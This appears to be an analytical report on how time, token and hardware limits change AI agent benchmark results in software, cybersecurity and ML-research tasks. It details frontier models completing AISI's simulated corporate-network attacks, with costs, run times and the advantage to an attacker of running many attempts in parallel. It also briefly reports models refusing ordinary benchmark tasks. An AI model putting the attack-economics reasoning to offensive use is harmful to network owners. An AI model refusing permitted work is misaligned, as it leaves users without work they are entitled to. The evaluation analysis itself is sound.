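Anthropic ran the benchmark in six configurations, from strict enforcement (1x) to no cap, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at 1x to 2.1% at 3x and 0.5% without a cap. The success rate did not change significantly up to 3x, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Without a cap, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under strict enforcement.

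Most of that gain came after the reliability problem was largely solved. Between 3x and no cap, errors fell by only 1.6 points while successes rose by almost 4, so the extra memory must have helped some runs that would not have crashed. Anthropic gives the example of a task that requires fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. This approach can succeed under a looser cap, but under a tight one it uses up the memory before the agent has written any code for the solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves with standard tools and pass under either setting.

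The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks that need less memory. With five times the usual memory, the score rose by 1.54 points on 227 problems, each attempted ten times.

None of these configurations changed the generation speed, so the experiment shows that conditions outside the model can move a score by several points, but it isn't evidence about serving speed. Separately, Anthropic has anecdotally observed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because delays on its API vary with traffic, but it has not measured the effect. A company that serves its own model can avoid this variation by reserving hardware for a test, but an outside evaluator usually can't.

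Based on these results, Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task its specified resources and setting the kill level higher, but low enough that the score stays statistically indistinguishable from the score under strict enforcement. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill level of three times the specified resources removed about two-thirds of the infrastructure errors without measurably changing the score. Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the configurations are known to match.

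### Eight hours for every task

In version 3.0, the maintainers' first change was to include the task's time limit in the agent's prompt, according to Terminal-Bench. The score therefore partly reflects how well an agent plans its time.

A stated limit can also change the result without cutting off the run. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, gave agents the same 26 tasks under different limits, changing only the limit and the time stated in the instructions. The limit affected both how long the agents worked and how well they scored. Across its leaderboard, only 7% of runs reached the limit without a submission, and in 59% the agent submitted with more than a tenth of its time left. Counting timeouts would therefore miss part of the limit's effect.

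On version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 passed almost the same share of tasks, 34.4% and 33.8%, but Sol used about half as many tokens and took more steps. At equal generation speeds, Fable would take much longer to generate its output, so a tight time limit or a slow server would probably lower its score more.

For version 4.0, the maintainers gave every task the same 8-hour limit. They say they followed Anthropic's method, running the tasks with plenty of room to spare and then picking a setting that did not affect the final results. They report that the leading models now rarely or never run out of time, and that most remaining errors are refusals or replies that exceed the maximum length.

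The two calibrations have different goals, though. Anthropic looked for the highest memory cap that kept the score the same as under strict enforcement, so agents still had some reason to use memory sparingly. The maintainers chose a time limit high enough that adding more time shouldn't change the score. On a curve of success against resources, Anthropic's 3x cap is near the end of the low, flat part, and the 8-hour limit is meant to be on the plateau at the top.

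A time limit on that plateau makes serving speed matter much less. At 60 tokens per second, the agent that needs 22 seconds per step could take about 1,300 steps in 8 hours. At 20 tokens per second, it could take 685. Under the old 5-minute limit, the same slowdown would have cut it from 13 steps to 7. The agent loses about half its steps under either limit, but with 685 steps it would rarely run out on a task that can be solved in a few hundred.

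Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes reached the limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard entry, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and the time it took varied widely. Most of these tokens must be input, which the scaffold resends at every step. Even if Sonnet wrote continuously for 8 hours at the 84 tokens per second that Wiedmann and colleagues measured, it would produce only about 2.4 million tokens per run, and a leaderboard entry has a few hundred runs. So we can't tell from the totals how long Sonnet spent writing, or whether faster generation would have prevented the timeouts.

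Sonnet also reached the maximum reply length. The maintainers had not enabled a setting that allows up to 128,000 output tokens, and they say it might have helped. A model given more time can still be held back by another limit.

### Efficiency or ability

A tight time limit rewards an agent for reaching a solution quickly, which is often what a user wants. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* sets a tight limit of 90 minutes for each of its 46 long tasks and gives partial credit for progress. The paper says that its ranking reflects how much an agent achieves in the time as well as whether it can do the task. Agents often made many correct moves in a row but failed to turn them into a finished product before time ran out.

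With a tight limit, the score doesn't distinguish a wasteful agent from an efficient one slowed by a busy server. A loose limit largely removes this problem, so it's better for finding out what a model can do.

A longer time limit doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) allows five hours per run, and 3.8% of its runs reached that limit. The hardest tasks were affected most, with 6.4% of runs timing out, compared with about 3% on the others. Among scaffolds that had any timeouts, the share ranged from 0.3% to 5.7%. Runs that timed out scored 20.7 on average, against 33.2 for the rest. Some of that gap may arise because stuck agents tend to keep going.

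Under the 8-hour limit, the score doesn't reward speed. An agent that repairs a program in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that takes seven hours, and an agent that tries everything until something works can match one that finds the right approach at once. The tests can also cost far more, since an unproductive run may continue for hours. An evaluator can recover much of the missing information about speed and cost by publishing the time and cost of each run beside the pass rate, as the maintainers did for cost in version 3.0. This is more useful to readers than a tight limit because it shows whether an agent failed or was merely slow. But the recorded times depend on the server, so they are comparable only if the evaluator also reports the generation speed.

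The limit also depends on the models available when the maintainers chose it. A future model that works productively for ten hours would run out of time, and so would a current model on a slow enough server. The maintainers now treat any change to an agent's resources as a new major version, which requires new runs. Correcting the tests only requires regrading the saved results.

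## How do time and token limits affect results on cybersecurity tasks?

Early security tests for AI agents stopped after a few steps. The UK AI Security Institute now lets an agent use tens of millions of tokens on one attempt, and some of its runs last more than a day. Because the limit is on tokens rather than time, a slow server has little effect on the score. But the score doesn't measure how long an attack takes, which defenders also need to know.

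### Flags and simulated networks

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the agent must exploit a security flaw to find a hidden string, the flag. Finding the flag proves that the attack worked, so a program can grade the attempt by checking the agent's answer against the flag. Each task is self-contained and tests a narrow skill. AISI has a private suite of these tasks, from beginner to expert level, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses results from 71 of them.

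A cyber range is a simulated network of many computers that the agent has to move through. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps, the last of which give the agent control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so evaluators usually report how many steps an agent completed as well as whether it finished.

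### From 15 steps to 50 million tokens

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 CTF tasks from four competitions and let an agent take 15 steps on each. It rated difficulty by first-solve time, the time the fastest human team needed in the original competition. First-solve times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, no agent solved a task with a first-solve time above 11 minutes.

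First-solve time measures a task's difficulty and does not limit how long the agent can run. An agent could spend an hour on a task with a first-solve time of 11 minutes, as long as it took no more than 15 steps. The measure is rough because it records the time of the fastest of many teams, so an average participant would take longer, and because a team may have worked on other challenges first.

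Small limits were reasonable for older models, which lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and soon stopped making progress, so a larger budget mostly raised the cost. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this was no longer true of the leading models. AISI and the security company Irregular had each run some of their private tests with much larger limits than usual, on models released up to and including November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, counting both input and output, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. Both condensed the older parts of each run so that the agent could continue after its context filled up.

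Success rates kept rising as the token budget grew, and newer models gained more than older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it can't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from 2.5 to 5 million, but takes ten times as many extra tokens. If the same pattern held under a time limit, a server twice as fast would help at most as much as one doubling of the budget, because the agent could use at most twice as many tokens. Going from 2.5 to 50 million tokens is more than four doublings.

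McFadyen and colleagues found that the performance of all ten models with CTF results was still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models also needed fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve, which would give them a further advantage under a time limit.

### What a token budget means in hours

A token budget that counts input runs down quickly because the scaffold resends the context at every step. Suppose an agent sends an average of 50,000 tokens of context and writes 600 tokens per step, and that waiting for the first token and running tools together take 12 seconds, as in the earlier example. Each step would take 22 seconds at 60 output tokens per second and 42 seconds at 20.

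| Token budget | Steps | Time at 60 tokens per second | Time at 20 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | about 50 | 18 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 50 million | about 1,000 | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| 100 million | about 2,000 | 12 hours | 23 hours |

The slower server nearly doubles the time but doesn't change the number of steps, so the agent should get the same score. But under the 15-minute time limit from the earlier example, the slower server nearly halves the number of steps. UK AISI uses the same limit to illustrate a CTF test in Inspect's documentation.

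With a budget of this size, money is usually the evaluator's main constraint. At 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost around $10 on average and always less than $60, but a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several attempts at each. To find a sensible limit, Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. When the limit is very low, almost no attempts succeed, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the limit rises, until most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. Both organisations' results on difficult tasks followed this pattern.

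The lowest point on that curve is a good place to stop for someone who wants the lowest cost per success. It may be too early for someone who wants to know the most a model can do, since continuing could produce a few more successes at a higher cost.

### Why AISI keeps a small budget as well

AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to track progress over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the low limit keeps results comparable between models, and that without it the best models succeed too often for the suite to measure them. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks estimated to take a human eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

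The token budget strongly affects the measured capability of a model. AISI summarises a model's results as a time horizon, here meaning the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that the model is expected to complete 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Across models released over the past year, the estimated trend in time horizon was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

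The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described the suite earlier in the year, so 14 hours is probably longer than any task the models attempted. The human times are also uncertain because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

A low token limit stops agents on the longest tasks first, and a tight time limit probably would too. In AISI's CTF results and in software tasks from the research organisation METR, the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, though with a lot of variation.

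### Results on The Last Ones

In *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on AISI's ranges. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, but no model finished the range.

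Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A later checkpoint of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", an industrial equipment range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

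AISI reports that no model it tested finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have seen the models complete different numbers of steps, but all of them would have appeared unable to complete the attack.

For the first Mythos checkpoint, the average number of steps was still rising at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected a larger budget to help. The newer checkpoint levelled off before the limit, at a high but not perfect average. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, but at a low level, apparently because the later steps were beyond its ability. When results level off, more tokens of the same kind of work have stopped helping, and the level they reach shows how far the model got.

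The 20 hours is an estimate of how long the attack would take a human, so a statement such as "the model completed a 20-hour attack" describes the amount of work, not how long the model took. AISI plotted the models' progress on this range against tokens, and a model can use 100 million tokens in half a day or a full day, depending on the speed of the server and the tools.

### Runs that lasted days

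Run times are available for AISI's hardest range, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models reached the goal in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
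|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

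If the agents had behaved the same way under a time limit, the run times suggest that every run would have failed with a limit of five hours. With a limit of 24 hours, at least six of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs would have succeeded, but at most five of GPT-6 Astra's eleven. GPT-6 Astra would then have looked much less capable of the attack, even though it succeeded every time it was able to continue.

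Serving speed may explain part of the difference between the two models, but probably not most of it. The median run of GPT-6 Astra, the older model, took 2.8 times as long as the other model's and cost 2.6 times as much. If the two models have similar prices per token, GPT-6 Astra used far more tokens, which would account for most of the extra time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 per second. The model probably wrote only a small share of them. At GPT-6 Astra's standard speed of 54 tokens per second, it could have written at most 3 million in that time. The rest must have been input, mostly context that was sent again, so the total is of little use for estimating how much time a faster server could have saved.

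AISI says that GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed where it failed if it had more time, more computing power or a different set-up, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026).

### Where the clock still matters

Security tasks can involve long waits that use no tokens. An agent may need to scan a network, where the speed depends on how quickly other machines reply, or search for a password, which can keep a processor busy for hours. An agent limited only by tokens can therefore run a slow search that would use up a short time limit.

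Many scaffolds also limit how long each command can run. UK AISI sets this limit to 3 minutes in the documentation's CTF example. McFadyen and colleagues used the same limit in their tests on software and mathematics, stopping any command that exceeded it and returning an error to the model. With this limit, a ten-minute password search fails no matter how many tokens remain, unless the agent runs it in the background and returns to it later. A faster language model would not shorten the search, but a faster processor could bring it under the limit.

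Each check on a background search is another step, so it uses tokens. If the agent from the earlier example checks every three minutes for an hour, it makes 20 calls and uses about a million tokens. That is 40% of a 2.5-million-token budget, but only 2% of a 50-million-token budget. With a small budget, an agent can run out of tokens just by checking on the search. It can avoid this by checking less often, if the scaffold allows long pauses.

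A single reply from the model can time out too. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for each reply in their main tests and repeated any run in which a reply took longer. Otherwise, a stalled server could have made a run fail despite the token budget.

### Competitions against people

In a live competition, everyone has the same deadline, and speed often affects the ranking. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two 2025 CTF competitions open to AI teams. About 400 teams entered the first, "AI vs. Humans", which lasted 48 hours. Several AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and the best finished in the top 5%. About 8,000 teams entered the second, "Cyber Apocalypse", and the best AI team finished in the top 10%.

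The entrants brought their own agents, so these ranks reflect the model, the scaffold and the serving speed together. The 48-hour deadline was also generous. Petrov and Volkov estimate that the agents could reliably solve challenges that took a typical human participant up to an hour. A faster server would mainly help an agent solve those challenges earlier, not solve more of them.

In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven teams entered systems that looked for flaws in open-source software and repaired them without human help. A correct submission earned fewer points the later it arrived, so a system could score higher on a faster server even if it found the same flaws. DARPA reports that the systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and that each task cost about $152.

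### What the results tell a defender

A result with a token budget shows what an attacker could achieve for a given cost. AISI's median cost of $168 on Zero Energy suggests that cost alone would not deter many attackers from targeting a network like the simulated one. But several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration error gave the agents access to internal systems they were not meant to reach at the start. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team watching for intruders.

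A real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" a team of defenders, according to an AISI passage quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Whether an agent could outpace the team depends on how long the attack takes, which a token-limited score doesn't measure. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly says these attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time.

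An attacker can start many runs at once and needs only one to succeed, so a team that responds within half a day may be too late even though the median is 15.4 hours. If AISI's twelve runs with GPT-6.2 Astra had started together, the first would have reached the goal after 5 hours and 18 minutes. If the other eleven had cost as much per hour as that run, all twelve would have cost about $600 by then. However, twelve simultaneous attacks would be easier to notice on a monitored network than one.

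Parallel runs help even more when a model succeeds only some of the time. If each attempt on The Last Ones has an independent 30% chance of success, ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. An attacker who runs all ten at once pays for ten runs but waits only about as long as one run takes.

The recorded times also depend on the server, so an attacker with faster serving could finish sooner. A clock-limited test, by contrast, can give false reassurance to a company that takes days to notice an intruder, because an agent that fails to break in within five hours may still succeed in fifteen. For a defender, the most useful result is the share of attempts that have succeeded by the end of each hour, along with the cost and the generation speed.

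After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre recommended continuous monitoring, rapid response and fixing vulnerabilities in internet-facing systems "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI's run times are consistent with planning in hours, but they can't show how quickly a particular company must act, because its network will differ from the simulated one.

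## How do time budgets affect results on research-engineering tasks?

In research-engineering tasks, an agent trains or optimises other models. This computation may take up most of the wall-clock time, and faster language-model inference can't shorten it. Wiedmann and colleagues' agents spent over half their time running commands, even though they mostly ran already-trained models. Training a new model can take hours.

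*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one Nvidia H100 GPU to improve a small language model's score on a chosen test. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions, and began training it on about 203,000 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, the command timed out with training 38% complete and nine hours still to go. The agent had by then used six of its ten hours, all but about 20 minutes of them on this training. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a training run, and eventually raised the score from 0 to 37.3%.

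Doubling the generation speed would have saved at most ten minutes of those six hours. A GPU about 2.6 times as fast would have finished the original training before the command timed out.

Token counts from a larger set of tasks give a similar result. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gave agents up to 24 hours for each of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. OpenAI's o1-preview generated about 15 million output tokens in total, or 200,000 per competition. At 60 tokens per second, generating 200,000 tokens would take 56 minutes, about 4% of a 24-hour run.

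### A 40-minute training run under an eight-hour limit

Suppose each experiment trains a model for 40 minutes and the limit is eight hours. An agent that needed no time to think could complete 12 experiments. An agent that writes 14,400 tokens before each experiment, at 60 tokens per second, spends 4 more minutes on each and completes 10. The table shows how many experiments fit at other speeds.

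| Training time per experiment | 60 tokens per second | 120 tokens per second | Instant generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 20 minutes (GPU twice as fast) | 20 | 21 | 24 |
| 10 minutes (GPU four times as fast) | 34 | 40 | 48 |

Doubling generation speed adds one experiment, while doubling GPU speed adds ten. But if training takes only 10 minutes, doubling generation speed adds six experiments. Generation speed therefore matters more when the hardware is fast or the experiments are small.

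An agent can also save time by writing the next experiment while the current one trains. In the example, it would then wait 4 minutes only once and complete 11 experiments at the original speed. *OWE-Bench* found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol start commands in the background and keep working more often than Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 do. At the longer limits, the two Claude models spend about half their time waiting for commands to finish, so instant generation could at most double their speed.

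More experiments help an agent only if it can use them. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on MLE-bench with different hardware. It reached at least Kaggle bronze-medal level in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU, 8.7% with one A10 (a modest Nvidia GPU), and 10.2% with two, differences small enough to be chance. In the logs they inspected, the agent never tried to use the second GPU. With the standard hardware, it produced a valid submission in only 55% of attempts, so the number of experiments was probably not the main obstacle for this model.

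### Where people overtook agents

RE-Bench, published by Wijk and colleagues in November 2024, made time budgets central to research-engineering tests. It has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, which METR later included in the suite it uses to measure time horizons. Human experts worked on the tasks for eight hours each, and the study compared people with agents at total budgets of 2, 8 and 32 hours per task. Agents did better than people at 2 hours but worse at 32.

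Each expert worked for eight hours, so the 32-hour result for people comes from several experts' attempts, not from one person working for 32 hours. On most of the tasks, both experts and agents could measure their progress exactly with a scoring function, which suits an agent that tries many variations quickly.

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found the same crossing in *PaperBench*, on longer tasks without such a function. An agent has to reproduce the results of a recent machine-learning paper without seeing the original code. They recruited eight people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning, and three of them attempted each of four papers. OpenAI's o1 was ahead at first but gained little after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook it after 24 hours. On the three papers with 48 hours of human work,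 they scored 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1.

On the same attempts, o1 would therefore have ranked above the PhDs with a six-hour limit for everyone, and well below them with a two-day limit.

These crossings involve models from 2024, and the point where people overtake agents depends on how long an agent keeps making progress. In *OWE-Bench*, which gives agents 4 to 18 hours per task, each doubling of the time adds roughly 5 points to the scores of the two GPT models. For the two Claude models, the gain from each doubling grows from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest. If an agent with that pattern started ahead of people, it would stay ahead for longer than o1 did. But nobody timed people on these tasks, so the benchmark can't show where the curves would now cross.

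### What the benchmarks allow

MLE-bench, PaperBench and PostTrainBench all set their main limit in hours, and each team also tried a longer one.

| Benchmark | Main limit | Hardware | Longer limit | Effect of the longer limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 24 hours | One A10 | 100 hours | GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8% |
| PaperBench | 12 hours | One A10 | 36 hours | o1's score rose from 24.4% to 26.0% |
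| PostTrainBench | 10 hours | One H100 | 20 hours | Agents often stopped well before 10 hours |

Only PostTrainBench makes its time limit a fixed rule. PaperBench doesn't restrict running time or hardware, and MLE-bench asks developers to report what they used, so two teams may publish scores for the same benchmark from runs with different time limits. Once the agent has finished, PaperBench runs the submitted code on a fresh machine with a 12-hour limit, though the agents' scripts took only 5.5 minutes on average.

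GPT-4o won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and then added to them slowly. The longer runs also allowed ten times as many candidate solutions, so time may not explain the whole increase. On PostTrainBench, agents reached about 10–12% after one hour, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models. Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten, so a five-hour limit would mainly have lowered the score of GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

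Evaluators sometimes use a plateau in agents' performance to justify a shorter time limit. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) stopped its agents after one hour on a version of PaperBench that grades only the code, because the original agents had improved little after that point. This saves money, but a newer agent may improve more in the later hours.

Newer models score much higher under similar limits. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2, run for 24 hours on 30 MLE-bench competitions, won medals in 62.5% of them. The best result in the original study was 16.9%, from o1-preview. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer study used a different selection of tasks and a more powerful GPU (an A100 instead of an A10). On PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 had led with 23.2%.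 *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 32.9% for Opus 4.8, also with ten hours and one GPU. The companies' own trained versions of the same small models score 51.1%.

Brilliantov and colleagues found that, even with the newer model, the quality of the best solution on MLE-bench rose quickly in the first few hours and levelled off by about 5 to 10 hours. Later gains came in occasional jumps. One of the four systems they plotted, AiScientist, lagged for most of the day and caught up in roughly the last four hours, so a 20-hour limit would have made it look considerably worse.

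### Time the agents leave unused

A longer time limit or a faster server does not help an agent that stops before time runs out. On PostTrainBench, which gives agents ten hours, GPT-5.3 Codex stopped after 53 minutes on average at its medium reasoning setting and scored 13.8%. At the high setting, it worked for 1 hour and 39 minutes and scored 17.8%.

Starace and colleagues removed the agent's ability to end the run early and changed the prompt to encourage it to work in small pieces. With the same 12-hour limit, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. Tripling the limit to 36 hours then added only 1.6 points. But the same changes to the agent and prompt lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%, perhaps because the new prompt suited OpenAI's models better.

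Stopping early is still common in newer agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave two agents large budgets of time and money for research projects, and both left most of their budgets unused. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. According to the study, a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard says that someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue every time it stopped before the ten hours were over. This makes its entry a poor comparison with agents that decided for themselves when to stop, even though the time limit was the same.

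An agent may also pace itself according to the time limit it is told. *OWE-Bench* tested this by telling Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours. When told it had eight, it scored 14.3 points higher on designing an aircraft and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. Most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours, and no run reached its limit. With the shorter limit, Opus often stopped work on the aircraft after roughly an hour. Re-scoring the eight-hour runs at the four-hour mark would not have shown the effect of the stated limit.

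GLM-5.3 worked for the same amount of time and got the same score on the aircraft task when its stated limit rose from 8 to 16 hours.

### When the limit changes the ranking

The best model under a short time limit may not be the best under a long one. *OWE-Bench* ran six models at limits from 1/128 of each task's full limit up to the full limit. At every limit up to an eighth of the full one, which is about an hour for a typical task, GPT-6 Astra scored 5 to 7 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2. They were level at a quarter of the full limit, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit.

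Astra's early lead probably comes from more than faster serving. Astra also scored higher than Fable at every token count that Astra's runs reached. Fable pulled ahead by using more tokens than Astra ever did. Faster serving might let Fable overtake Astra sooner, but it wouldn't raise the score Fable reaches with its first million tokens.

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested ten open models on four Kaggle competitions with much shorter limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds. The data in these competitions are small tables, so training is quick and writing can take a larger share of the time. At 60 tokens per second, an agent could write at most 14,400 tokens in 240 seconds. An agent that went over the limit got no score for that run, even if it had already saved a valid submission.

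Pinchuk names the best model at both the shortest and longest limits for two competitions, and the leader changed in one of them. MiniMax-M2.1 was best at forecasting foot traffic at all three limits. At 240 seconds, it was also best at predicting which bank customers would leave, but gpt-oss-120b led at 1,200 seconds. The winning scores were 0.927 and 0.928 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so this is weak evidence that the limit changed which model was better.

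More time usually helped, but not reliably. In 23 of the 40 combinations of model and competition, the median result never got worse as the limit rose. If time had no effect and the three results fell in random order, this would happen in about seven. But the agents also received different instructions at each limit, and the instructions for the 1,200-second limit focused on one method, XGBoost. The improvement may therefore come partly from better instructions.

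The scoring in *TML-bench* also hides some of the effect of speed. Each score is the median of five successful runs, so a slow model's timeouts lower its separately reported success rate but not its score. The overall leaderboard also rescales the results at each time limit, giving the best model 1 and the worst 0. The average can therefore be higher at 1,200 seconds just because the other models are closer to the best one.

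### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can use an eight-hour budget for one long attempt, four two-hour attempts or sixteen half-hour attempts, and keep the best result. Shorter attempts give the agent more chances to find a good approach but less time to develop it. Splitting the budget improves the final result when the gain from choosing the best of several attempts exceeds the loss from shortening each one.

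According to *OWE-Bench*, the best way to split the time in RE-Bench differed between agents. Some scored highest with many half-hour attempts, while others did better with two-hour attempts. The choice affects any comparison with people. An agent that stops improving after half an hour looks weak in a single eight-hour attempt, but may look much stronger if judged by its best result from sixteen half-hour attempts. A person given sixteen attempts would have to read the task and set up the code each time, and would remember the earlier attempts.

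Long computations limit how short each attempt can be. A 40-minute training run doesn't fit into a 30-minute attempt. In the earlier example, a two-hour attempt has room for two training runs, so four attempts complete eight experiments instead of ten. In each attempt, the agent can also improve on its first result only once.

On MLE-bench, GPT-4o seemed to benefit more from repeated attempts than from a single longer one. With six 24-hour attempts, it won a medal in 17.0% of competitions, about the same as o1-preview in one attempt. With a single 100-hour attempt, it won a medal in only 11.8%. The six attempts used 144 hours in total, so the comparison isn't quite even. More importantly, the 17.0% figure includes every competition where any of the six submissions would have earned a medal, and an agent that has to submit just one wouldn't know which to choose.

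*OWE-Bench* avoided this problem in a randomised test of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on five tasks. Each model had either the full time for one attempt or half the time for each of two attempts. With two attempts, it submitted the one that did better on the examples it could see. A half-length attempt scored 9.7 points lower than a full-length one. Choosing between two attempts recovered 4.0 of those points, so the single full-length attempt still scored 5.7 points higher. The gap would have been 3.4 points even if the model had always submitted the better of its two attempts.

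The advantage was largest, at 13 points, on the model-training task. The two approaches tied on filling gaps in satellite images and on page layout, where halving the time lowers scores least. This fits the idea that splitting does the most harm when each experiment takes a long time, though five tasks are too few to establish it.

Brilliantov and colleagues found a similar result on MLE-bench. Given 24 hours in total, the agent won more medals in one continuous session than in a series of separate attempts of up to six hours each, whether or not later attempts built on earlier ones. Part of the difficulty was choosing the best submission. With independent attempts, the agent's chosen submission ranked 6.8 percentile points below its best one. In the continuous session, the gap was 1.9 points, probably because the agent checked all its solutions in the same way.

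The older agents may have lost little by starting again because they had mostly stopped improving. The newer ones keep building on their work for hours, so they lose more when interrupted. A comparison that splits the budget can therefore overstate an older agent's ability and understate a newer one's.

### Is equal clock time fair to people and agents?

Giving people and agents equal time is appealing because it matches a practical decision. A laboratory with one GPU free until Monday wants to know whether a person or an agent would get further with it. A 40-minute training run takes 40 minutes for both, so neither can win simply by having more computing power. If the agent reads a paper in seconds and the person needs a morning, the laboratory would benefit from the agent's speed.

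Working hours for people and agents are rarely measured in the same way. Participants in PaperBench worked part-time over four weeks and recorded their hours, including those when an experiment ran unattended. They could use AI assistants, and any time they spent thinking about the problem between sessions didn't count. Their result is also the best of three attempts, whereas o1's is an average over three. All of this favours the people. The comparison is even less equal in MLE-bench, which awards medals by comparing an agent's 24 hours of work with that of contestants who often had weeks or months but lacked some of today's methods.

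Runs of equal length can also differ greatly in cost. Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour run of o1 cost $400 in model use, or about $33 an hour. In the newer MLE-bench study, a 24-hour run of GLM-5.2 cost about $12 in model use, and renting the GPU would cost between $24 and $85. When an agent is this cheap, its user may prefer to let it work for a week instead of stopping it when a person would have finished. At equal cost, the agent would get far more hours than the person, and their ranking could reverse.

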